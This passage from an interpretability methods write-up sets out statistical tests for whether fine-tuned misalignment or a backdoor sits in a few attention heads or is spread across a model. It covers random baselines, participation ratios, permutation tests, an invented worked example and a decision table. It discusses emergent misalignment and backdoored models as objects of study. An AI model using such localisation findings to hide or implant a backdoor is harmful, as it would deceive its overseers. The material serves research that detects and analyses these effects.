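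Shi and colleagues treat random circuits as a reference distribution for a statistical test. If a chosen group beats all n random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). The misalignment study used ten random groups, so a test on any one model couldn't give a p-value below 0.09, whereas 99 groups could give 0.01. Someone who tests 20 units separately should also apply the Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use when they test many edges. It divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 20, so each unit would need at least 399 random comparisons.

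Large random groups can also help when the ranking finds nothing, because the ranking might have missed a small group, for instance one whose members are redundant. If an experimenter restores a new random half of all units in each of many draws, a behaviour that depends on one unit will vanish in about half of the draws and stay intact in the rest. If either of two units is enough to sustain the behaviour, it will vanish in about a quarter of the draws. With 200 units that contribute equally and additively, nearly every draw will remove between 43% and 57% of the gap. Similar results across draws are therefore much better evidence of a distributed mechanism than a failed search.

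### Counting effective units

The participation ratio summarises how evenly an effect is spread. If eᵢ is the share of the behaviour gap that disappears when unit i alone is restored, the ratio is

(sum of the eᵢ)² / (sum of the eᵢ²).

For effects of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 1 and the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36. The ratio is 1/0.36, or about 2.8 effective units. Four equal effects would give 4, and a single non-zero effect would give 1.

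The formula works only for non-negative effects. For effects of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, it gives 0.33, which makes no sense as a number of units. Units that suppress the behaviour should therefore be counted separately.

Setting negative values to zero also inflates the ratio when there are many units. Suppose one neuron accounts for the whole gap, 1,000 others do nothing, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.01. The positive errors add up to about 4, and the ratio comes out near 24 instead of 1. Dropping units whose effect changes sign across resamples removes most of this error.

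Redundancy distorts the participation ratio more seriously. Suppose units A and B are copies, either of which is enough to produce 80% of the gap, and unit C adds the other 20%. Restoring A or B alone has no effect, so the measured effects are 0, 0 and 0.2. The ratio is then 1, because only C, the least important unit, has a measured effect. The ratio also can't distinguish two units that are both required from two that each add half the gap, because effects of 1 and 1 give the same ratio of 2 as effects of 0.5 and 0.5.

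Researchers should therefore report the plain sum of the effects alongside the ratio, since the sum is well below 1 for redundant units and well above 1 for units that depend on each other. The effects of a mixture of redundant and dependent units can still add up to 1, so the group curves remain the main evidence.

### Testing whether the circuit changed

The swaps show which changed weights matter, but not whether training also changed the circuit. A single overlap figure is hard to interpret because of the noise floor. Méloux and colleagues recommend running at least 100 bootstrap resamples and including a warning if a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

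A permutation test can compare copies trained for the behaviour with control copies. With five of each, an experimenter maps all ten circuits on the same prompts, at the same size, and calculates

D = average Jaccard index within the two kinds of copy − average Jaccard index between them.

If the averages are 0.60 and 0.45, D is 0.15. The experimenter then recalculates D for each of the 126 ways to divide the ten copies into two groups of five. If learning the behaviour had made no difference to the circuit, the real division would be no more likely than any other to give a large D. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, with a D of at least 0.15.

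The p-value can't be lower than 1/126, or about 0.008. With three copies of each kind there are only ten divisions, so even the clearest result would have a p-value of 0.1. Mapping the same copies on more prompts makes each circuit more reliable, but only more training runs increase the number of divisions.

Comparing the base model with one fine-tuned copy requires a different version of the test. The experimenter splits the prompts into, for example, ten sets with no prompts in common, maps the circuits in both models on each set, and randomly swaps the base and fine-tuned labels within each set. The average overlaps should exclude pairs of circuits from the same prompt set, since shared prompts could make them look alike. This version can show that these two models differ by more than the choice of prompts would explain, but not what fine-tuning with another seed would produce.

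A low p-value doesn't prove that the model uses a new mechanism, because more confident answers or a switch between equally good circuits could also produce it. High overlap is also weak evidence if the units are heads and blocks, because Li and Subramani found an index of 0.56 even between different tasks.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical model with 500 attention heads, each with its own weights, an adapter changes only those heads. The base model shows the behaviour on 2% of held-out prompts and the fine-tuned model on 42%, a gap of 40 points. Restoring five heads to their base weights lowers the fine-tuned model's rate by 30 points, to 12%. Transplanting the fine-tuned versions of the same five heads into the base model raises its rate by 8 points, to 10%. Matched random groups of five heads move the rate by 1 point in either direction.

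With 500 prompts and one answer to each, the standard errors of the two main effects would be at most about 2.6 and 1.5 points, so neither effect is likely to be noise. One percent of the heads are necessary for 75% of the gap, but they are not sufficient, because they produce only 20% of it by themselves.

Restoring the five heads leaves only the changes in the other 495, which produce 10 points on their own. The changes in the five heads produce 8 points on their own, and all 500 together produce 40. The remaining 22 points appear only when both sets of changes are present. The change is not evenly distributed, since restoring just five heads removes 30 of the 40 points, but those heads don't store the behaviour by themselves, because 22 of those 30 points also depend on changes in the other heads.

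The size of that dependence varies with the scale. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives −3.89 for 2%, −2.20 for 10%, −1.99 for 12% and −0.32 for 42%. On this scale the five heads add 1.69, the other 495 add 1.90, and all 500 add 3.57, almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. The five heads might therefore contribute nearly half of an additive total, with the same contribution raising the rate more from 12% than from 2%. Log-odds of an average rate are only a rough guide to effects on single prompts, so the experimenter should repeat the swaps with the continuous score.

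Transplanting larger groups would show how many other heads the five depend on. If transplanting 20 heads adds 35 points, the mechanism is small but includes more than the five heads. If it takes 300 heads to add that much, a few critical heads depend on changes spread across most of the model.

The misalignment study is the closest existing experiment to this test. It put the five selected heads' outputs into the base model and measured how far this moved the model's activations towards the misalignment direction, but not whether the model gave misaligned answers. The shift was about 22% of the full difference for the medical model, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one. How much of the behaviour those heads can produce alone is still unknown.

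### From results to conclusions

The table needs cutoffs. In the invented case, a "small" group could mean at most 1% of the units, "most" could mean at least 70% of the gap, and "little" could mean at most 25% of it. These values are arbitrary, but fixing them beforehand prevents an experimenter from adjusting them to fit a preferred answer. For a backdoor with one fixed reply, the stricter rule that Masiak and colleagues used for TopKLoRA would be better. Each conclusion applies only to the units, behaviour and training method tested.

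| Restoring a small chosen group | Transplanting the same group | Random groups | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes most of the gap | Adds most of the gap | Small matched groups do little | Localised in that group |
| Removes most | Adds little | Small matched groups do little | Concentrated necessity without sufficiency |
| Removes little | Adds most | Small matched groups do little | A small sufficient group, with a backup elsewhere |
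| Removes little | Adds little | Large groups remove similar amounts in every draw | Distributed |
| Removes little | Adds little | Large groups remove nearly everything or nearly nothing | Probably localised, but the ranking missed the units |
| Removes most with base weights but little with control weights | Any result | Small matched groups do little | A change that the control training also produces |
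| Removes most, but the group differs between seeds | Adds most | Small matched groups do little | Localised in each copy, with no fixed location |
| Removes most | Any result | Small matched groups remove about as much | Undecided, because the behaviour is easy to break |
| Any other result, or an error range that crosses a cutoff | Any result | Any result, or no fair match | Undecided |
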